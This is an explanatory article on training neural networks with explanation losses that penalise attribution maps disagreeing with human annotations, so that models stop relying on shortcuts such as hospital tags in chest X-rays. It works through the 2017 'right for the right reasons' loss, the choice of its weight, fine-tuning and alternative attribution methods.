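# Aligning a Model's Reasoning with Annotated Explanations through Attribution Losses

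## Background: shortcuts, attribution maps and annotated explanations

An explanation loss, or attribution loss, is an extra term added to the loss used to train a neural network. Each training example needs both the correct answer and a marking, usually made by a person, of the parts of the input that should or should not count towards that answer. During training, an algorithm scores how much each part of the input contributed to the network's prediction, and the extra term grows with the distance between those scores and the marking. Researchers devised these losses for networks that answer correctly but rely on the wrong evidence.

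A well-documented case comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained and tested pneumonia detectors on 158,323 images from three American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

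Much of the higher figure probably came from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861. The network scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two systems. One strong clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, though most other regions were also enough to identify the hospital.

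A spurious correlation can exist in the data without affecting the predictor (*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, 2026), so the presence of such a clue does not prove that the pneumonia network used it. Zech and colleagues provided better evidence with an experiment that held the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the score rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

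### Why accuracy on similar data cannot reveal a shortcut

A classifier is a model that gives each input a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a neural network may have millions of them. Training requires labelled examples and a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label, so it is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, that show how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Training repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its slope.

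This loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favour a network that uses the features people intended over one that reaches the same probabilities from other features.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed the consequence by training a small network on a toy problem, telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, every star was in the top right or bottom left, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: look at the shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or look at the position. The usual test set is a held-out random portion of the same data, so position predicts the label there too and all three rules do well. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and label, the network fell to random guessing, which showed that it had learned position.

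Position here is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task. Researchers also use the terms spurious correlation, confounder and Clever Hans behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's posture. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several shortcuts in medical images: the hospital, the make of scanner, surgical ink on skin, chest drains and the letters that mark left and right.

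An out-of-distribution test uses data that differ systematically from the training data, for instance because the shortcut no longer predicts the label. The test that exposed the star-and-moon network's shortcut was of this kind, and so is a test on X-rays from a new hospital. For text, *ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used data sets from other sources, real examples that people had edited to change their meaning, and template sentences that each test one linguistic ability.

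The problem persists in newer and larger models. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so a patient who has one has already been diagnosed. An earlier network scored 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites those figures and looks for the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a model that learned from medical images and text. The gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812, but patterns of confidence inside the network suggest some use of drains. The drain labels were also unreliable. Of the five images the team inspected by eye, three showed a drain that the automatic labelling had missed.

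Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) report a more drastic result in *Mirage*. They trained a text-only language model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays, and it beat both the leading image-reading models and the average radiologist on the held-out questions. When they removed the images from six visual benchmarks, four leading models of late 2025 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. A model can therefore score high on such a benchmark while making very little use of the images.

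### Attribution maps: the input gradient and occlusion

An out-of-distribution test requires data in which the shortcut fails, and sometimes collecting such data would be unethical. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input variable. But a third model, made of readable rules, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

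The pattern was real, because asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Test patients from the same hospitals had received the same care, so measuring accuracy on them did not expose the problem. A hospital that sent asthmatics home because of the prediction would have put them in danger. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the pattern too, worried about what else the networks might have learned, and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma rule, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

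In a neural network, a column's influence runs through many weights, so it is harder to read off or correct. An attribution map shows part of this influence. It is a list of scores, one for each input feature (a pixel, region, word or column), that estimate how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. An algorithm computes the map after the model has made the prediction.

The two simplest kinds fit on an invented image of four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One pixel shows a hospital tag, two show lung and one is an empty corner. Suppose that the model's score for pneumonia is

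score = 4 × tag + 1 × upper lung + 1 × lower lung + 2 × corner − 2.

For the brightness values below, the score is 2.7, which the standard logistic formula turns into a probability of 0.94.

| Pixel | Brightness | Input gradient | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital tag | 1.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Upper lung | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lower lung | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Empty corner | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The input gradient measures, for each pixel, how fast the score would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It is calculated in the same way as the gradient in training, but with respect to the inputs instead of the weights. Occlusion covers one pixel at a time, here with black, runs the model again and records how far the score drops.

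Both methods rank the tag highest, which is a warning sign that the model may be using a shortcut. They differ on the corner, where more brightness would raise the score but there is nothing to cover up. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) noticed the same thing in text in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They found that input gradients also highlighted words that were absent from a document but would have changed the prediction if added.

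In a real network the slopes vary from one input to the next, and each describes only a very small change. In the example, the logistic curve is already rather flat at a probability of 0.94, so the slope of the probability at the tag is only 0.24, yet covering the tag lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.21. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be too small to be informative far from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to another, but they hold that gradients are exactly what a method needs to constrain that boundary. Gradients also take less computation than occlusion, because one backward calculation gives the scores for every pixel, while occlusion needs a new run of the model for each pixel or patch.

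Occlusion is closer to a direct measurement of reliance, meaning how much the model's output changes when a feature is changed or removed. However, the result depends on what replaces the hidden feature. In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) tried several replacements before settling on a vector of minus ones. According to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), which also covers more elaborate techniques, every attribution method depends on some choice of this kind.

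### What an annotated explanation looks like

An annotated explanation has the same layout as an attribution map, with one entry per feature. The entries are usually 0 or 1, and a 1 can mark either a feature that should matter or one that should not, depending on the method.

For images, the most detailed form of annotation is a mask, which marks individual pixels. A radiologist produces one by outlining a suspicious lesion on a scan. A mask can also mark a shortcut as irrelevant, such as the small grey square that Ross and colleagues added to a corner of each picture in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Their network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures. A bounding box, which is a rectangle around an object, is coarser than a mask. For questions about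 pictures, Ying and colleagues scored each box by its importance to the answer.

For text, the annotation is a set of highlighted words called a rationale. Joshi and colleagues distinguish two ways to make one. An annotator can read each example and mark the words that support its label, or someone can write a single list of words for the whole task and have a program find those words in every example. The list takes far less work but doesn't account for context.

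In a table, the annotation often marks whole columns. Ross and colleagues added four measurements of iris flowers to thirty columns of breast cancer data, matching them so that the flowers also predicted the diagnosis. A network reached 92% accuracy on this combined data, but only 81% when the flower columns were removed from the test set. The annotation marks those four columns as irrelevant in every row. In the asthma case, this type of annotation can push the influence of the asthma column towards zero, but it cannot indicate that asthma raises the risk.

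### The method and its names

In this method, the network makes a prediction for a training example, and an attribution technique scores the input features for that prediction. A distance function compares these scores with the annotated explanation. Training then reduces the sum of the ordinary loss and this distance, which is multiplied by a weight the researcher chooses. Examples without an annotation contribute only the ordinary loss. Researchers hope that a network whose attribution maps match the annotations will also rely on the features that people intended.

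The idea has many names, partly because separate communities arrived at it. Ross and colleagues called it "right for the right reasons". Work on language models tends to use *explanation regularisation* (e.g. Joshi and colleagues), though Ying and colleagues use *feature importance supervision*. Some computer-vision papers call it *model guidance*. *Going Beyond XAI* (Gao, Gu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field under the name *explanation-guided learning* and lists other variants, including explanation supervision and explanation alignment.

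*Explanatory interactive learning* is a somewhat wider term. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) use it in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* for a loop in which the model selects an example, predicts its label and shows an explanation to a person, who corrects either one before the model trains again. They mainly target predictions that are right for the wrong reasons, such as those of a network that recognised horses in photographs by a source tag in the bottom left corner. The correction can be applied through an explanation loss or through new training examples with the same label and a scrambled tag. With the new examples, the loss doesn't include an attribution map.

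Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced the forerunner of these methods in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They used film reviews in which an annotator had highlighted the phrases that made each review positive or negative. They made each contrast example by deleting a highlighted phrase from a review, and required a linear classifier to be more confident about the full review than about the contrast example by a set margin. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Highlighting roughly doubled the annotation time for three of the four people they timed.

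The margin used by Zaidan and colleagues sets a minimum for the difference in score between the full review and the review with a phrase deleted. That difference is exactly what occlusion would assign to the deleted phrase, although they did not compute attribution maps. Ross and colleagues thought that earlier work on rationales was either too domain-specific or did not fully connect generating explanations with correcting them. Their loss connects the two through the input gradient, which is available for any differentiable model.

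## How the explanation loss works

Training with an explanation loss minimises a sum of two terms:

total loss = task loss + λ × explanation loss.

The task loss is usually cross-entropy, and the explanation loss is the distance between the attribution maps and the annotated explanations. The weight λ sets how much a mismatch in the explanation counts relative to a mistake in the prediction. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) wrote the objective in this general form in *Interpretations are Useful*.

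One of their examples is a collection of skin photographs in which about half of the harmless lesions, and none of the cancers, have a coloured patch beside them. They gave each patch a target score of 0, so the explanation loss for a photograph is the size of the attribution technique's score for its patch. In general, the loss can be any distance between the map and the mask. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) mentions the sum of absolute differences and binary cross-entropy, which treats each pixel's score as a predicted probability that the annotator marked it.

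Both terms depend on the same weights, and each training step follows the gradient of their sum. The terms need not conflict, because several rules often fit the training labels equally well, as with the stars and moons. The explanation loss can then favour one of these rules without lowering accuracy much. For example, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) reports that the two losses fell together during training, and that accuracy on validation data stayed close to that of a model trained on cross-entropy alone.

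### The 2017 loss, term by term

The loss that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2017 has three terms:

total loss = Σ over examples [ −log p(correct label) + λ₁ × Σ over features (A × g)² ] + λ₂ × Σ over weights θ².

The cross-entropy term, −log p(correct label), rewards right answers. The term with λ₁ is the explanation loss. The term with λ₂ keeps the network's weights θ small.

The annotation matrix A has one row per training example and one column per input feature. An entry is 1 if the feature should be irrelevant to that example and 0 otherwise. An example without an annotation has a row of zeros. Because every example has its own row, the same pixel can be irrelevant in one picture but not in another.

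Ross and colleagues add up the log probabilities of all the classes. The input gradient g is the slope of this sum, or the rate at which it changes when the feature increases slightly. Multiplying by A keeps only the slopes at the marked features. Squaring makes positive and negative slopes count alike and gives large slopes the most influence.

Ross and colleagues used logarithms because these performed best in practice. The four-pixel X-ray from the previous section suggests why. The slope of the probability at the hospital tag was only 0.24, although the model relied heavily on the tag. The slope of the summed logarithms there is −3.5. They also tried the logarithm of the predicted class's probability alone. The sum over classes gave slightly more stable results, perhaps because the predicted class switches abruptly at the decision boundary.

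The weight penalty, also called weight decay, is a standard way to make a network's output vary more smoothly. It does not use the annotations, but Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, suspect that in many methods of this family it accounts for much of the reduction in the model's reliance on shortcuts.

If every entry of A is 1, the explanation loss penalises all input gradients equally. Drucker and Le Cun had shown in 1992 that a penalty on all input gradients can improve accuracy on new data. In his thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) relates the two methods by explaining that the annotations direct a general smoothing technique at particular features.

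### Why the loss shrinks gradients and does not enlarge them

Ross and colleagues decided against having annotators mark the relevant features and using a loss that requires large slopes there, because the slope at a relevant feature should often be small far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be. Suppose that a model's probability depends on one relevant feature with a weight of 3. The slope of the probability is 0.75 where the probability is 0.5, but only 0.14 where it is 0.95, even though the feature alone determines both predictions. By contrast, the correct slope for an irrelevant feature is 0 everywhere.

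A simpler remedy is to delete the marked features. *Correcting Classification* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2021) points out that if people know the irrelevant features before training, they can preprocess the data and need no new technique. Deletion would work for the four flower columns in the breast cancer table. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty because human annotations can be imprecise, and deletion would remove any useful information that an annotator had marked by mistake. The penalty also avoids having to choose a replacement for each deleted pixel or word.

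### A worked example with two models

In this example, a classifier has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes. Only x1 belongs to the intended task, but x2 always equals x1 in the training data, so x2 is a shortcut. The table compares the logits of two models. A logit is the score that the logistic formula turns into p, the probability of the positive class.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
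| Logit | x1 + 2 × x2 | 3 × x1 |
| Logit at the training point (1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Task loss there | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Explanation loss there, before λ₁ | 3.28 | 0 |
| Sum of squared weights, before λ₂ | 5 | 9 |
| Logit at the test point (1, −1) | −1 | 3 |
| Probability of the positive class there | 0.27 | 0.95 |

At (1, 1), which belongs to the positive class, both models give a probability of 0.953. They also agree at every other point where x1 = x2, so adding more training data of this kind would not make their task losses differ.

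With two classes, the summed logarithms are log p + log(1 − p). The slope of this sum with respect to an input is that input's weight times (1 − 2p). If the annotation marks x2 as irrelevant, the explanation loss for model A is (2 × (1 − 2 × 0.953))², or about 3.28. Model B gives x2 a weight of 0, so its explanation loss is 0.

The weight penalty alone favours model A because it is smaller when the influence is spread over both inputs. With the λ₂ of 0.0001 that Ross and colleagues used, this advantage is only 0.0004, and a λ₁ of 0.001 is enough to outweigh it.

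The link between the inputs does not hold at the test point (1, −1). The correct label is still positive because x1 is positive. Model A now gives the wrong answer, while model B gives the right one.

The explanation loss can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut. The factor (1 − 2p) is 0 when p = 0.5, so the loss is 0 there whatever the shortcut's weight. In the example, model A has a logit of 0 and an explanation loss of 0 at the point (2, −1), yet changing x2 from −1 to 1 would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.98. With more than two classes, the loss is also 0 when all the classes are equally probable. The gradient can be zero in other cases where the model relies on a shortcut.

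### How to set λ

Researchers usually choose a setting like λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. This can fail here because a model that uses the shortcut also scores well on validation data that contain the shortcut.

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until λ₁ times the explanation loss is about as large as the cross-entropy. In their tests, values in this range gave the highest accuracy on data without the shortcut, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. Far larger values made the cross-entropy negligible, and the network did no better than guessing. *Right for the Right Reasons* mostly used λ₁ = 1000. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) repeats the advice to match the two terms.

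The first training step from model A at the point (1, 1) shows the effect of λ₁. The table gives the slope of the total loss with respect to each weight, leaving out the tiny weight penalty. Training moves each weight against its slope, so a weight with a negative slope increases.

| λ₁ | Slope for the weight of x1 | Slope for the weight of x2 | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.047 | −0.043 | both weights rise |
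| 0.015 | −0.038 | +0.012 | x1 rises, x2 falls |
| 1 | +0.61 | +3.88 | both weights fall |

With an explanation loss coefficient of 0.015, the two terms are equal, at about 0.049 each, and the step moves model A towards model B. With a coefficient of 0.001, model A keeps strengthening the shortcut. With a coefficient of 1, the weight of the relevant feature also falls, because a less confident prediction has a smaller explanation loss.

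The right value of λ depends on the scale of the attribution map, so no single value suits every explanation loss. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 and found that a weight of 1 was enough.

### Why training needs second derivatives

The quantity g is a slope with respect to the inputs. Reducing it requires calculating how it changes with the weights, which means taking the slope of a slope. In the two-input example, g for the shortcut is its weight multiplied by (1 − 2p). Raising that weight changes g both directly and through its effect on p. In a deep network, the software runs a backward calculation to obtain g, then differentiates through that calculation.

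Penalising input gradients is computationally demanding. Rieger and colleagues note that every component of the network must be twice differentiable and that even the simplest gradient penalty more than doubles the memory needed. When they applied the 2017 loss to the skin photographs, they could process only 16 images at a time because of memory limits. Their own method avoids this problem by using an attribution technique that computes its scores during the forward pass. Bekkemoen and Langseth instead penalise activity inside the network.

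Input gradients are still much faster than techniques that rerun the model on altered inputs. LIME, for instance, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Ross and colleagues measured 1.54 seconds per handwritten digit for LIME and 0.000045 seconds for the input gradient. The difference matters because training needs a new attribution map each time it processes an annotated example.

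### The experiments of 2017 and later tests of the same loss

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on small networks with hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. They built one data set of 5 × 5 pixel images in four colours so that either of two rules would separate the classes perfectly. In one class, the four corner pixels all had the same colour, and the three pixels in the top middle all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without annotations, the network learned the corner rule every time.

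When the annotation marked the corners as irrelevant, the network switched to the top-middle rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images (5% of the data set), or only 50 (0.2%) when every minibatch, the small group of examples used for one training step, included annotated images. Over a wide range of intermediate λ₁ values and annotation counts, the network used a mixture of both rules.

The test images obeyed both rules, so accuracy could not show which one the network was using. Ross and colleagues inferred the rule from the input gradients, which the loss had shrunk. Their tests in which the shortcut was missing or misleading are therefore stronger evidence than the colour experiment that the loss changed what the network relied on.

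On the same images, annotations can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. When the annotation marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without annotations. Marking only the corners as irrelevant lowered accuracy when examples were scarce. The top-middle rule may be harder to learn, since three pixels can differ in 24 ways while four corners can match in only 4.

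The combined iris and breast cancer table had only 100 rows, so Ross and colleagues averaged results over 350 random splits into training and test data. Removing the iris columns from the test set lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 11 percentage points. A network trained with those columns marked as irrelevant had almost the same accuracy with and without them. Because this test removed the shortcut itself, the result is direct evidence that the second network relied on it less.

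The result was similar on Decoy MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits with grey squares. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose from 55% to 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on plain digits.

Ghitu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with other networks and harder data. They divided each test set into groups, for instance harmless lesions with a patch, harmless lesions without one, and cancers. The table shows the average accuracy over the groups and the accuracy in the worst group for ordinary training and training with the 2017 loss, in per cent.

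| Data set | Average, ordinary | Average, 2017 loss | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, 2017 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 63.9 | 92.2 | 22.4 | 85.4 |
| Skin images with an added coloured square | 50.3 | 68.4 | 48.4 | 68.3 |
| Film reviews with an added name | 50.0 | 71.4 | 0.1 | 64.7 |
| Skin photographs with real patches | 82.0 | 72.5 | 51.7 | 63.0 |
| Plant images with a distracting background | 70.8 | 74.5 | 52.5 | 64.8 |

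The gains are large where the researchers added the shortcut themselves. They are smaller and less certain on the two data sets with natural shortcuts. On the plant data set, worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 21 points. On the skin photographs, worst-group accuracy improved, but average accuracy fell by almost ten points.

Rieger and colleagues had already found that training with the 2017 loss on skin photographs lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.75 on test images without patches. Limited computer memory kept them from searching widely for good settings, so the comparison may be unfair to the method.

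A likely cause of such losses is that the penalty also weakens the influence of relevant features. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) tested a harder version of Decoy MNIST in which the digit and the decoy swap places at random. The gradient penalty reduced the decoy's contribution but also the digit's, probably because it made the network's output too smooth.

### Finding another explanation without annotations

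Sometimes nobody knows in advance which features are misleading. For these cases Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which uses the same loss but fills the matrix A automatically:

1. Train a model with A set to 0 everywhere.
2. Compute its input gradients on the training examples, and set A to 1 wherever the gradient is large, typically at least 67% of the largest value.
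3. Train a new model with this A, which discourages it from using the features that mattered most to the previous one.
4. Add the new model's most important features to A and repeat, until accuracy drops or the attribution maps stop changing.

The result is a series of models that use different features, and an expert then decides which of them is right for acceptable reasons.

On the colour images, the procedure found the corner rule, then the top-middle rule. The third model had noisy attribution maps and its predictions were random, as expected with neither rule available. However, Ross and colleagues had raised λ₁ to a million for this model, so the penalty may have outweighed the task loss, and they warn that the model's accuracy may be misleading.

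On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored the accuracy reached on plain digits. The first model had relied on the grey squares, so the procedure marked them without human help. By the last repetition, when A also covered much of the digits, some predictions used the squares again. On newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, the most important words changed from model to model, but test accuracy was unstable.

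The procedure depends on the first model using some features much more than others. In his thesis, Ross describes a simple failure with two inputs, each of which can separate the classes on its own. The network uses both, so A becomes 1 everywhere after one round and nothing makes the later models differ. In the worked example, this would happen if the weights of x1 and x2 were both 1.5, and the weight penalty favours that solution.

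To remedy this, Ross trains the models at the same time and penalises the similarity of their input gradients. The similarity is the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point along the same line and 0 when they are at right angles. Two models that both weight x1 and x2 equally would score 1, while a model that uses only x1 and another that uses only x2 would score 0. In the two-input problem, this penalty produced the two separate models.

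### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

Ross and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, starting with random weights and applying the explanation loss from the beginning. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned the task, perhaps by using a shortcut, and briefly trains it further with the explanation loss added.

One reason to fine-tune a large model is that retraining it from scratch is often impractical. Bekkemoen and Langseth add that, before training, people have to guess which features the model will misuse, and a wrong guess restricts it unnecessarily. After training, an annotator can look at the model's attribution maps and reject only the regions it should not have used. On Decoy MNIST, this feedback raised accuracy from 72.5% to 97.0%. On skin photographs, precision (the share of cancer predictions that were correct) rose from 28% to 32%, but the share of cancers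 that the model found fell from 90% to 80%.

Fine-tuning on the explanation loss alone can reduce accuracy, because nothing rewards correct answers. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) measured the effect on vision transformers, a common type of image model. Their explanation loss raises attribution scores inside automatically generated masks of meaningful parts, such as a bird's beak and wings, and lowers them elsewhere. They fine-tuned on only 1,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

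To protect accuracy, they added a cross-entropy term whose target is the model's own predicted class, so the term needs no correct labels. The table shows one model's percentage accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard models tend to get wrong.

| Fine-tuning loss | ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 81.5 | 16.1 |
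| Explanation loss only | 79.8 | 18.0 |
| Explanation loss and own predictions | 82.6 | 24.1 |
| Explanation loss and correct labels | 82.6 | 21.4 |

Removing the classification term causes a drop of only 1.7 points on ordinary pictures in this comparison, though Elisha and colleagues call the drop severe. The difference is larger on ImageNet-A, where most of the gain disappears. They describe the term as keeping the model consistent with its original predictions, but in their formula the target is whatever class the model currently predicts. If fine-tuning changes a prediction, the term will therefore reinforce the new one.

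Baniecki and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss with correct labels when they fine-tuned chest X-ray models on 668 annotated images. They measured the hit rate, which is how often the attribution map pointed inside the region that radiologists had outlined. For a collapsed part of the lung, the hit rate rose from 0.11 to 0.58, while the AUC stayed at 0.84. They then inverted the masks, which trained the maps to point away from the disease. The hit rate fell to 0.03, but the AUC was still 0.83. The task loss can therefore preserve accuracy whether the annotations are right or wrong, so stable accuracy after fine-tuning is not evidence that the annotations improved the model.

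A task loss does not always prevent accuracy from falling. When Ghitu and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image network with the 2017 loss, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5%, while a score for the network's sensitivity to relevant features compared with irrelevant ones rose only from 48.5 to 51.6.

Penalizing input gradients also makes fine-tuning take more computation. Researchers often freeze the early layers of a pretrained network and adjust only the last few, so backpropagation can stop when it reaches the frozen layers. Rieger and colleagues point out that with a penalty on input gradients, it must continue through those layers to the pixels.

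## Which attribution to fit and how to measure the gap

The 2017 loss of Ross and colleagues combines two separate choices. Its attribution is the input gradient, and its distance is the sum of squared gradients over the features marked as irrelevant. Other explanation losses change one or both. They all have the form

explanation loss = D(a, m),

where a is the attribution map, m is the annotated explanation and D is a distance function. In the formulas below, m is 1 for a feature that should matter and 0 for one that should not.

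Both the attribution and the distance must be differentiable with respect to the network's weights. If the attribution is a gradient, as in the 2017 loss, the network must be twice differentiable.

### Attributions built from input gradients

Let f(x) be the model's score for the class being explained. Input times gradient multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

Input times gradient needs one backward calculation, like the plain input gradient. On the four-pixel X-ray it gives 4 for the hospital tag, 0.5 and 0.2 for the lung pixels and 0 for the corner. Occlusion with black gives the same scores because that model's output is a weighted sum of the pixels. A feature with the value 0 always scores 0, so the method misses any shortcut that consists of a black pixel. It also fails where the output has levelled off (saturation), because the slope there is close to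 0 however much the feature contributed.

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the slope along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the X-ray example, the probability of pneumonia is 0.12 for a black image and 0.94 for the real one. Integrated gradients assigns 0.70 of this rise to the tag, where the slope of the probability was only 0.24. With a black baseline, however, dark pixels still score 0. The method is also slow, because one map takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) cites a case where training took up to 30 times as long as usual.

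Their alternative, expected gradients, replaces the fixed baseline with random training examples:

aᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ,

where x′ is a random training example and α a random number between 0 and 1. A dark pixel can now receive a score. If the corner of the X-ray has an average brightness of 0.3 in the data, its score is (0 − 0.3) × 2 = −0.6. During training, a single draw per example is enough, because the errors average out over many steps. This adds only one gradient calculation per step, although each individual map is noisy. A point between two images is also a blend that looks like neither, and the network's slopes there may say little about real images. Sarpong and Commey list such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of failure in attribution methods.

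Erion and colleagues compared these techniques on 18 measures of whether an attribution finds the features a model uses, all on synthetic data. Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17, mostly by small margins. Plain input gradients did about as badly as a random ordering on the 12 measures that depend on the sign of the scores, but did clearly better than random on the six that use only their size. The 2017 loss squares its gradients, so the weakness with signs does not affect it.

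### Attributions taken from inside the network

Grad-CAM is a technique for convolutional networks, which process an image with small filters. Each channel of such a network's last convolutional layer is a coarse grid that records where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM adds up these grids:

aⱼ = max(0, Σₖ wₖ × Aₖⱼ).

Here Aₖⱼ is the activity of channel k at grid position j, and wₖ is the average slope of the score with respect to that channel. The calculation takes little compute because backpropagation stops at this layer, but the map is coarse. Hagos, Belton and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-Aware eXplanation Based Learning*, used maps of 14 × 14 cells for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels and can contain both a small shortcut and part of the object. Replacing negative values with 0 also discards evidence against the class.

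Transformers divide the input into tokens, such as words or image patches, and each layer updates every token with information from the others. The attention weights are the proportions of this mixture:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ/√d),

where q and k are vectors of length d that the network computes from the tokens. The weights cost nothing extra, and a loss on them needs only ordinary derivatives. But they show how much token i takes from token j, not what it takes or whether this affects the output. After a few layers, each token also contains information from many others.

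Attention rollout tries to trace this mixing back to the input. For each layer it averages the attention weights over the layer's parallel attention heads, then averages the result with the identity matrix I, since each token also keeps its own content. It then multiplies the layers together:

R = Â_L × … × Â₂ × Â₁, with Â = (A + I)/2.

Attention rollout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, but it ignores the layers between the attention steps and gives the same map for every class. Gao and colleagues say that explanation losses commonly use Grad-CAM and attention as attributions, though Rieger and colleagues caution that attention is often not the same as an explanation.

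Rieger and colleagues used contextual decomposition, which scores a whole group of features at once. It splits the class score into two parts,

f(x) = β(x) + γ(x),

where β is the contribution of the chosen group and γ is everything else. The split starts at the input and continues through each layer. A layer that computes weighted sums applies the same weights to both parts. For a ReLU, a common unit that turns negative values into 0, the usual rule is

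new β = max(0, β), new γ = max(0, β + γ) − max(0, β).

If β is 2 and γ is −3, the unit outputs 0, but the rule assigns 2 to the group and −2 to the rest. The group can therefore receive a large score from a unit that contributes nothing, and a different rule would give a different map.

Their method, called CDEP (contextual decomposition explanation penalization), converts β to a probability scale and penalises its absolute difference from a target. CDEP needs no second derivatives, but it was slower than the 2017 loss in their own small test on Decoy MNIST. One pass through the training data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the 2017 loss, 17.8 with expected gradients and 4.7 with ordinary training. They expect CDEP to have a speed advantage when the early layers of a large network are frozen. Erion and colleagues, who developed expected gradients, attribute CDEP's reported speed advantage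 over their method to errors in the CDEP team's reimplementation, and say that expected gradients often trains faster.

Scoring groups of pixels makes it possible to penalise colour separately from shape, which a pixel mask cannot do. Rieger and colleagues gave every handwritten digit in the training set a colour that revealed its class, then inverted the colours in the test set. CDEP penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but not shape. This raised test accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while accuracy with the 2017 loss stayed at 0.2%. On the skin photographs, CDEP raised the AUC on images without patches from 0.87 to 0.89. Leaving the photographs with patches out of the training data gave 0.88, so CDEP's gain over this easier remedy was small.

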